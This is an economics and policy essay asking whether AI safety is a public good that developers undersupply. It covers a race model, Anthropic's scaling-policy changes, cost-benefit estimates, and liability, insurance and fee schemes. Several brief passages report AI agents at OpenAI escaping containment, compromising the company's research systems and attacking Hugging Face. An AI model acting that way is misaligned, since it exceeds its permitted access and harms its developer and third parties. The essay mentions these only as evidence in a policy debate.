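Publicizing a flaw too widely before a repair is ready can do harm. The software industry usually publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a repair becomes available if that comes first, so that users have time to update before attackers learn what to look for. The delay also makes a developer's claims hard to check. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

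Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that the details have not changed. Schneier's complaint about repairs is better supported. By 2 November maintainers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or about one in eight. Some of the others were recent reports, and some may have been false alarms. A repair protects a computer only once someone installs it. After a flaw is found, protection therefore still depends on maintainers and users who may never have had access to the model.

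### Bricks and light

The argument for state provision can still hold even though many safeguards are private or club goods, because private goods can be used to produce a public good. A lighthouse is an example. Its bricks are private goods, since a brick in the tower cannot also be in a house, and a brickmaker can refuse to deliver until somebody pays. The light is a public good because any passing ship can steer by it without dimming it for the next, and the keeper cannot hide it from ships whose owners have not paid. A coast may lack a lighthouse even if bricks are cheap and plentiful, because no shipowner wants to pay for a light that serves everyone.

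The same reasoning applies to an expert's time. Suppose a reviewer charges $200 an hour and needs ten hours to repair a flaw in a free program with 100,000 users. The repair costs $2,000 and is worth five cents to each user, or $5,000 in total. Each hour of work is worth $500 to the users together but only half a cent to any one of them. The market for reviewers works, since anyone with $200 can hire one for an hour, but no single user has reason to do so.

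In general, it is worth buying more of a private input until

(MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ) × MP = *w*

The sum in brackets is the combined marginal benefit from Samuelson's condition, MP is the extra protection that one more hour of work produces, and *w* is the price of that hour. The benefits still add up across everyone, even though the work is a private good.

So for the argument to hold, protection from severe harm must be a public good, but the safeguards that provide it can be private, club or public goods.

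The means of providing a safeguard still affect how much protection private money can buy. The British ports that collected lighthouse dues could turn ships away, even though no passing ship could be kept from using the light. A developer can likewise sell access to a model, and some of its customers' repairs will protect people who paid nothing. Developers can also make donations, as Anthropic did in April when it gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Later, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Such contributions provide some protection without the state, but there is no guarantee that they will be large enough.

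The way to supply more protection also depends on the kind of safeguard. Reviewers' time is rival, so supplying more of it means hiring or training more people. An unpublished finding already exists, and its owner could release it, or a law could make it a publicised good by requiring publication. Opening access to a dangerous model to everyone could reduce the protection that access was meant to provide. The public nature of AI safety therefore doesn't mean that every safety tool should be free to all. Firefox users can benefit from Mythos Preview's work without using the model, provided that Mozilla makes the repairs and they install them.

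## Whether developers supply too little safety

Developers already pay for some safeguards that protect people who never buy from them, but the argument for state provision holds only if they spend too little on them. Writers on regulation sometimes assume this. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists among its assumptions that developers' incentives "are not aligned with the public interest". Whether that is true depends on how much of the harm a developer would bear itself and what it would lose by being more careful than its rivals.

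### Private costs and shared benefits

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $10 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm. If the developer would bear only $3 million of that harm, the measure costs it more than it saves, so it skips the measure. It would take the measure if it bore $12 million of the harm, even though the cost and the total harm are the same.

The developer needs to bear only slightly more than a third of the harm to make the right choice here, because the measure costs a third of what it saves. If the measure cost $25 million and prevented the same harm, the developer would have to bear more than five-sixths of that harm. So developers may take the cheapest and most effective measures on their own but leave out many others that are worth their cost.

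Competition can change the result even for the developer that bears $12 million. Suppose the measure also delays a product, so a developer that takes it alone loses $5 million in sales to its rival. The table shows the developer's gain or loss compared with neither company taking the measure. It leaves out any harm from the rival's model.

| | Rival takes the measure | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
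| **Developer takes the measure** | +$2 million | −$3 million |
| **Developer skips it** | +$5 million | $0 |

The developer is $3 million better off skipping the measure, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so neither company takes the measure, although each would gain $2 million if both did. The lost sales are not a loss to society, since the rival makes them instead, but they are enough to change the developer's decision.

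Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, described the situation facing AI laboratories as a prisoner's dilemma in an interview with Gilson (2026). In his account, each laboratory reasons that it should stay in the race because the danger will come whether or not it slows down, and because it may be more careful than the others.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

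1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

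The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When μ is 10, dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and it has now made that win riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

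*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*)

If the answer is above 1, the teams choose total safety. With two teams, and μ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. The risk rises because a team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

How much risk the teams take depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own, weak teams take large risks to catch up, while strong teams take smaller ones. If every team knows all the capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, so the runner-up prefers any chance of success to losing. If the leader's safety level were above 0.3, the runner-up could win by taking fewer precautions. The leader therefore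 lowers its safety level to 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

With μ at 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

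Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. Ignorance is always safest, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues, since openness usually seems like a way to build trust.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

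These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, equal enmity between all the teams, and precautions that always slow a team down. Its designers suggest several refinements, such as giving teams only rough knowledge of one another or letting the level of enmity vary between them.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) question whether AI development is such a race. They point out that there may be no finish line, only competition to stay ahead, and that a company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Being first may also bring little advantage, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and wait until the regulations are clearer. They still expect pressure on safety if being first brings at least a moderate advantage and several companies are closely matched.

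A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* also objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. OpenAI's experience in July supports this. Its agents compromised its own research systems, so weak containment harmed the company even if it saved time.

### Why developers might do enough

Selfish companies in other industries often make safe products. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the standard economic explanation. Customers pay less for a product they know is dangerous, and a company that sells one damages its reputation and may face lawsuits or stricter regulation. If markets work well and everybody has perfect information about the harm a product could do, a company that cares only about profit should invest the efficient amount in safety. Most companies also employ people who care what their products do to others,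 which gives the companies another reason to be careful.

This explanation works best for safety that customers want for themselves, such as reliability. It works less well when customers can't judge the danger. Few airline passengers can assess aviation software, and Askell and colleagues expect buyers to find complex AI models just as hard to assess. Developers may also misjudge the risk.

Market pressure also fails to protect people who are not customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers drivers, who could have chosen another car, and pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase. Liability can make a company pay for this harm, but only up to what the company has. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite an estimate that Covid-19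 cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion that caused a similar pandemic could pay for at most a sixteenth of the damage.

In a May 2025 forum discussion of the essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Matthew Barnett argued that the interests of developers and the public hardly differ when it comes to the very worst harms. A factory can let its waste flow downstream to other people, but if a developer's AI killed everyone, its own founders and employees would die too and its shares would be worthless. He adds that the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also spread well beyond the company that came first. A developer that weighs its own risks and benefits is therefore weighing a large part of everyone's. In his view, laboratories appear to race because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much growth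 is worth.

This is a serious challenge to the public-goods argument because both start from the fact that nobody can escape an extinction. That fact makes preventing extinction a public good, but it also gives developers their own reason to prevent it.

That reason may still be too weak. A person who expects to die along with everyone else has a selfish reason to protect their own life, or their family's, but not eight billion lives. American policymakers value preventing a death at about $10 million, which implies that a typical person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of dying. If a rich founder would pay a hundred times as much, or $10 million, the founder would still take the risk to gain $1 billion, while 330 million Americans would together pay $33 trillion to avoid it. Founders who care about other people would be more careful, but they would have to care a great deal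 to be as careful as the public would want.

The race model leads to a similar conclusion. Its teams lose everything in a disaster, as Barnett says real developers would, and they take risks anyway because they don't want a rival to win. Barnett's argument therefore depends on enmity being low. It probably is low for a patient who needs a new drug and doesn't care which company's AI helps to discover it, but a company that comes second could lose most of its market.

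Barnett also draws on an earlier model by Jones, in which a single planner decides for society whether to continue developing AI. Such a model can't show that competing companies would make the same decision. Jones himself thinks they would not. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he writes that laboratories' actions have "huge externalities" and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

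Even if developers disagree only about the facts, the most optimistic one can set the level of risk for everybody. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse. Suppose each of five developers would release the same model if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at below 1 per cent, and their estimates are 0.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5.5 per cent. The developer with the lowest estimate releases the model, although the average estimate is 3 per cent.

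Barnett's point about benefits still holds despite these replies. If AI leads to cures and developers cannot charge for their full value, the public loses something whenever a safety measure delays those cures. Development that competition has sped up is therefore not necessarily too fast.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer refusing to restrain itself alone. In 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic has dropped the pledge. One executive justified this by saying that unilateral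 commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, cites a "collective action problem". The total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept this reasoning in the July 2026 version.

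This is close to what free-rider theory predicts, except that a free rider skips the safety measure even when its rivals take it, whereas Anthropic says it would match them. It has adopted extra commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. If Anthropic is sincere, it needs reliable evidence of what its rivals are doing more than it needs a penalty for defecting, but its promise to match them requires no action until they act.

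Competition is also only part of the explanation. According to both versions of the policy, the situation Anthropic fears, in which it would pause while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons for the change in its announcement of the February policy. Its tests often could not determine whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for action by the whole industry. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable states' top-priority cyber operations is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

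The same announcement contains evidence against the free-rider theory. To comply with its earlier policy, Anthropic built filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated this set of safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Anthropic describes this as a "race to the top", in which companies have reason to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them. Anthropic is judging its own record, but the pattern fits the cost example. Developers took the affordable measures, and Anthropic backed away from its promise where acting alone might have been very costly.

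Anthropic's argument assumes that if one developer paused, the others would carry on much as before. In the discussion of *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, a commenter called Larks suggested that a rival under less pressure might slow down as well, and that a follower that copies the leader would have less to copy. Carl Shulman, one of the three researchers behind the race model, replied that both were possible but that he still expected the gap between leader and follower to narrow. They were discussing countries, but much of the reasoning also applies to companies.

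OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after incidents. A pure free rider would avoid a pause, since most of the benefit goes to others. But an incident also changes what the developer stands to lose. After the attack on Hugging Face, another escape could have driven away OpenAI's customers, brought lawsuits or damaged its research systems again. In terms of the earlier example, its share of the harm may have risen from $3 million towards $12 million. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will pay for safety after a visible failure, but weak evidence that they spend enough beforehand, since OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks before the attack.

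Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for coordination in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", as did an employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic similarly says in its policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the relevant frontier developers. A company content with its own pace would have little reason to ask for limits on everyone, but one that wanted to slow down and feared doing so alone would. Such appeals are therefore evidence against Barnett's view that laboratories differ only about the facts. The evidence is weak, because asking commits a company to little and a leading company may benefit from rules that hold back its competitors. The employees' letter shows what some people in the industry want, but it doesn't bind their employers.

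### How much safety would be enough

To say that developers supply too little safety, one needs some idea of the right amount. Jones estimates how much a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. His model has one decision-maker who stands for the whole population, so it counts the benefit to everyone, as Samuelson's condition requires. This person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best division satisfies

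*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, *δ* is the probability of extinction, and *η* is the percentage by which that probability falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With a life valued at $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year, *V* is about 180. With low guesses of 0.01 for *η* and 1 per cent for *δ*, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, which implies spending a little under 1.8 per cent of income.

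Jones then solves a fuller version of the model. In the main case, the chance of extinction over ten years is 1 per cent without spending to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this case. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year for the ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The following results each change one assumption.

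| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A future generation as large as the present one also counts | 29.5% |

The numbers are high because Jones puts a high value on life. He compares them with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount. His 1 per cent risk is lower than many researchers' estimates. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI outlets, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

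Because nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values chosen at random from ranges he considered plausible, such as 0 to 2 per cent for the initial risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent.

Society should spend nothing on reducing the risk when even the first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Jones gives a rough test that multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best spending is zero. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3, and the best spending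 would fall from 15.8 per cent of GDP to zero.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much risk the money would remove. Jones assumes a figure and tests a wide range around it, but he has no data on what safety spending achieves. His results show that a modest risk of extinction would justify a great deal of spending if the spending worked reasonably well.

Shulman and Thornley start instead from measures that the US government could fund now against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the whole set would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. To value that reduction they use the methods that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution:

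- The lower risk would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting that sum by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the case doesn't depend on concern for distant generations. The assumptions about money are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. But both figures for risk reduction are their own judgements. They defend the lower figure by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world in 2025, and argue that the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand.

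Their result supports spending on catastrophes in general more than spending on AI safety. Research on AI safety and governance accounts for up to $10 billion of the cost, or about $1 billion a year, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. They do not estimate the benefit of the AI spending separately, so the whole set of measures could pass the test even if the AI spending alone did not.

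Actual spending is harder to establish. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation, which is 2 per cent of what they would allow for AI in a single year. In 2026, Anthropic promised software defenders gifts, credits and free use worth at most $139 million in total. Neither figure is close to a total for the industry or the government. Any such total would depend on what counts as safety, since some safety work also improves the product.

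Comparisons with Jones's estimates are correspondingly rough. In his interview with Gilson, he puts 1 per cent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and says that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Impatient_Longtermist (2025) claims in the title of a post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, that safety needs more than a thousand times its current funding (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). Some caution is warranted because the pseudonymous author wrote the post with the help of AI and its figures are inconsistent. It converts 1 to 8 per cent of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, but if 1 per cent is $290 billion, 8 per cent is about $2.3 trillion.

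A precise total would probably not change the comparison much. If Americans spent $10 billion a year on AI safety, that would still be about a thirtieth of Jones's 1 per cent. His estimate covers spending by anyone, so the shortfall would be shared by governments, donors and developers. The comparison also leaves out restraint, which may not appear in any safety budget.

A bigger uncertainty is how much more money would help. Funding more reports of flaws in open-source software, for example, would achieve little without funding for more repairs.

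## Whether market failure justifies state action, and of what kind

Even if developers supply too little safety, a government would not necessarily supply the right amount. A council building a flood wall, for example, might put it in the wrong place or pay too much for it. Arthur Pigou, who made the classic economic case for taxing harmful externalities, warned in 1932 against comparing real markets with the best arrangement "that economists in their studies can imagine". He wrote that public authorities suffer from ignorance, pressure from interest groups and corruption.

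Anomaly (2015), in *Public goods and government action*, quotes this warning alongside similar ones from Paul Samuelson and Hal Varian. Samuelson thought that a public good gives society a reason to look at how the market is doing, but that the right response depends on many facts outside his theory. Anomaly, a philosopher, suggests seven questions to ask before the state steps in:

1. How much do people want the good now?
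2. How much would they want it if their preferences were stable and well formed?
3. Do the benefits of providing it exceed the costs?
4. Do the benefits and costs fall fairly?
5. Would governments or markets provide it more efficiently?
6. If public policy made the good public, should the state supply it or change the policy?
7. Is state provision paternalistic, or morally objectionable in some other way?

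### What people want and who would lose

Nobody sells protection from an AI catastrophe, so there is no market price from which to infer what people would pay for it. Economists sometimes ask people what they would pay for a public good such as a clean lake, but the answers are unreliable. In one survey that Anomaly cites, some people said they would pay more to preserve each of three wilderness areas than to preserve all three together. Respondents also don't have to pay the sum they name, so they may choose one that makes them feel generous.

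People have little reason to study AI risk, since one person's opinion hardly affects policy. Anomaly gives the example of parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of a now-retracted study that linked it to autism. Many of them wanted governments to drop their vaccination rules, but that demand was no reason to drop them. Anomaly therefore asks what people would want if their desires were consistent and their beliefs survived scrutiny.

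This test works for the vaccine because the evidence is clear, but it is less decisive for AI because well-informed people disagree about the risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority, so demand for safety doesn't depend on ignorance of the technology. But someone can want more research without accepting slower progress, and experts can't speak for everyone who would lose out from slower progress. Officials could also abuse the idea of informed demand by claiming to know what people would want if they understood more. Anomaly acknowledges this danger and would limit officials' discretion because of it.

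Whether the benefits exceed the costs depends on the measure, but estimates by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley suggest that a good deal of spending would be worthwhile if it worked. Anomaly thinks a measure should probably go ahead only if it passes a cost-benefit test, and that even then it may be wrong for other reasons, such as unfairness.

Suppose a safety rule delays an AI-designed medicine by a year, and 2,000 people die waiting for it. The rule also lowers by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people, which saves 10,000 lives on average. Under the Kaldor–Hicks principle, a policy is acceptable if the winners could compensate the losers out of their gains. The rule might pass that test, but nobody can compensate a patient who has died. Under the stricter Pareto principle, a change is acceptable only if it leaves nobody worse off, so the rule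 would fail, as would almost every other law.

A government can reduce the unfairness by choosing safeguards that cause little delay. It can also choose who pays for them. If taxpayers do, people who never use AI share the cost with developers' shareholders. A fee on developers puts the cost on those who create the risk and, through higher prices, on their customers. That seems fairer, though a flat fee would burden a small developer more than a large one.

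The people who lose from slower progress also matter for a claim by the philosopher David Schmidtz. Anomaly quotes him praising the public-goods argument for "the minimal nature of the normative assumptions" it needs. The argument assumes only that state action is sometimes the one feasible or affordable way to get something that each person sees as beneficial, or would if well informed. It doesn't have to assume that the state should make people equal or virtuous.

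An egoist and a utilitarian could both accept this argument for preventing human extinction. But if a safety rule delays a medicine, a patient who needs that medicine could know all the facts and still see the rule as a loss. The rule moves risk from other people onto that patient, so justifying it takes a stronger moral premise than Schmidtz's.

Paternalism is less of a problem. Anomaly follows Gerald Dworkin in calling a law paternalistic if it overrides people's judgement about conduct that affects only themselves. A rule requiring developers to contain their agents protects other people, as compulsory smallpox vaccination does. A ban on asking a chatbot for advice about one's own diet would be paternalistic, but the argument from severe harm to the public does not support such a ban.

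### Whether law makes safety public

Another objection is that the public-goods argument would justify too much. Baltzly (2020) points out in *Concerning Publicized Goods* that a government can turn almost any private good into a publicised one by guaranteeing it to everybody, as it does with public parks and could do with wireless internet. If being public were enough to justify state provision, a government could justify providing almost anything by first promising it to everybody.

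Defenders of the argument usually reply that the state should provide only those public goods whose benefits exceed their costs. Baltzly answers that officials would have to test every good they might guarantee, including goods nobody has made yet, which is an impossible amount of work. On this view, being public only makes a good eligible for state provision.

This is a bigger problem for a general theory of what states are for than for the case for AI safety. Baltzly accepts that a cost-benefit test can be sensible for any particular good, and a government deciding about AI safety has only a limited set of measures to test. It still has to test them, because the fact that safety is a public good isn't enough to justify them.

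In *What is Public Health?*, Anomaly describes a related "conversion problem", in which policy makes private choices costly to everyone. If a government requires people to buy home insurance and forbids insurers to charge more in places that flood, everyone in the insurance pool pays more whenever someone builds on a flood plain. Building elsewhere therefore becomes a public good. The government could ban houses on flood plains, but it could also let insurers charge more for them.

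Stronger liability would change how much protection AI developers supply, but that protection would still be a public good. A sceptic might disagree, arguing that AI safety is public because the law lets developers escape paying for the harm they cause. If courts made developers pay every victim in full, a developer would have good reason to reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic. But it still couldn't protect its customers while leaving their neighbours exposed, because a virus would spread from one to the other. Anomaly's example is different, because letting insurers charge by risk would make the choice of where to build mostly private again.

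Some AI safeguards become public goods through policy. If a government promised to cover firms' losses from AI break-ins, each firm's security would become partly a public good, since taxpayers would save money whenever it prevented a break-in. Limiting the promise might then be a better remedy than state provision.

Anomaly also worries that officials lose public support when they stretch "public health" to cover contested moral aims. Governments could make the same mistake with AI safety by using the term for every complaint about AI. The public-goods argument is stronger if it is limited to severe harm.

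### Whether governments would do better

People can supply some public goods by agreement. In an assurance contract, each party promises to contribute only if enough others do, so nobody has to fear contributing alone. David Hume observed in 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people can't. Frontier developers are few, like Hume's neighbours, and Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' precautions works much like an assurance contract. But a developer can refuse to sign, and new ones can enter the market. A court may also have to enforce the contract against those who sign, so this solution may still depend on the state.

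State action has its own problems. The first is that officials know far less about AI models than the developers do, so they may approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one.

In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) propose that governments fund and run their own AI models for the public to use. They argue that building AI would give officials practical experience that they can't get by regulating from a distance. As they admit, a public model has to compete with private ones or risk becoming irrelevant. Officials could still learn from building it, but this would be expensive, and a government can gain some of the same expertise for less money by hiring people to test private models.

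Industry may also capture the regulator, so that the agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. A rule on frontier AI could cost a developer billions of dollars, while most voters have little reason to read it, so the developer will usually lobby harder than the public. It might want weak rules, or strict ones that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Published test results and protection for whistleblowers make capture harder to hide, but developers still have a reason to attempt it.

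Power over AI is also dangerous. An agency that can stop a company from training a model could use that power to help a government's friends or punish its critics. Even an honest decision can do widespread damage. The US export-control order of June 2026, for example, cut off Glasswing's partners from a model they were using to repair important software. A state that built the most capable models itself would have even more power. Court review, narrow legal powers, and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them reduce the danger.

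Governments also want AI to advance quickly, because they expect it to bring economic growth and military strength. Hume thought magistrates could be trusted with bridges and harbours because they gain nothing by neglecting them. But a government may gain by neglecting AI safety, as a company does in the race model. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). Dividing power within the state helps less with AI, since a president, a legislature and a regulator may all want their country to win the AI race.

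These are good reasons to distrust governments, but Pigou's warning also applies to comparing a flawed government with an ideal market. The comparison has to be with the flawed market that exists, in which OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The problems also affect some policies more than others. A regulator that approves models in advance needs a lot of information and power, more than an official who awards research grants.

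| Means | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Leaves developers to find the cheapest safeguards | Damage too large to pay for, or with no provable cause |
| Compulsory insurance | Adds inspectors with money at stake | Catastrophes too large or unfamiliar to insure |
| State fee based on risk | Makes developers pay before a disaster | Nobody knows the true risk |
| Rules and audits | Can stop harm before it happens | Weak tests, poor information and capture |
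| Research funding | Pays for knowledge that everyone can use | Doesn't make developers use it |
| State testing | Gives officials their own evidence | Needs access, and power to act on the results |

### Liability and insurance

Liability doesn't require officials to know in advance which safeguard is best, because a developer that must pay for accidents has reason to find out. Under strict liability, the developer must pay even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it can usually avoid paying by following ordinary industry practice, so developers pay little when the industry's standards are low.

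Liability fails if victims can't prove who harmed them, and it can't make a developer pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A $1 billion safeguard would halve that chance, which is worth $5 billion to society. The table shows how little of that value the developer would gain under ordinary liability.

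| Arrangement | Expected cost to the developer and any insurer | Saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Liability plus $20 billion of insurance | $0.7 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Fee equal to the expected damage | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Only the fee would make the safeguard worth buying. Insurance helps a little, because the insurer's $20 billion is also at stake, but most of the damage still falls on people whom neither company could compensate.

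Trout takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and estimates that the largest technology groups could pay that much themselves but several start-ups could not. The company figures date from 2025 and are badly out of date. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, whereas Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put it above $65 billion by the end of July 2026. More developers could probably pay $20 billion now, but none could pay for another pandemic as costly as Covid-19.

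Insurance can also create moral hazard: an insured company may be less careful because it no longer bears the whole loss from an accident. Insurers try to counter this by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover those that won't take precautions. Compulsory insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout, whose employer insures AI but did not fund the research, thinks they could, mainly because an insurer would press developers to do safety work that competition leads them to neglect.

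The effect of an insurance law would depend heavily on its details. Trout expects little from a rule that makes many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover. If the rule allowed it, insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would use their own insurance subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only the leading developers to insure, for at least $2 billion against named catastrophes, and would bar such subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The developers could then form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own, or the government could make insurance companies share the risk.

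The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. The law makes plant operators alone liable for accidents, so it is clear who needs insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist company, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and bases its premiums partly on what they find. The state has also agreed to cover some losses in return for a fee. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) criticises how the government set that fee, which was a fixed multiple of a plant's maximum power output, so operators couldn't reduce it by running their plants more safely.

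Trout proposes that AI developers pay the state a fee before each large training run, based on the harm the model is expected to do. Governments find it hard to refuse help after a disaster, so taxpayers already carry much of this risk for nothing. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
2. Independent experts and developers estimate how likely those disasters are. The agency pays more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common, a method designed to reward honesty if people expect most others to be honest.
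3. The agency calculates each developer's fee, perhaps leaving out that developer's own estimates so that it can't lower its fee by lying.
4. The money helps to pay for safety research and other AI programmes in the public interest.

No government could compensate anyone for human extinction, so for that risk the fee would act only as a tax on dangerous activity. It could still change a developer's behaviour, because the developer would pay it before any such catastrophe.

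The main weakness is that the risk is hard to estimate. If experts can't tell whether the chance of a disaster is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, the fee could be ten times too high or too low. Insurers have a mixed record of pricing uncertain risks. Cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which suggests they had allowed for something like it. But their losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout (2025) blames on a pandemic that few had priced in. Insurers could similarly fail to price in a new danger from AI.

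### Rules, audits and research

Governments can require safeguards before anyone is hurt, but they often wait for a disaster. In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid medicine that it had tested for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. It contained a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Waiting for a disaster makes no sense if the first one could be irrecoverable.

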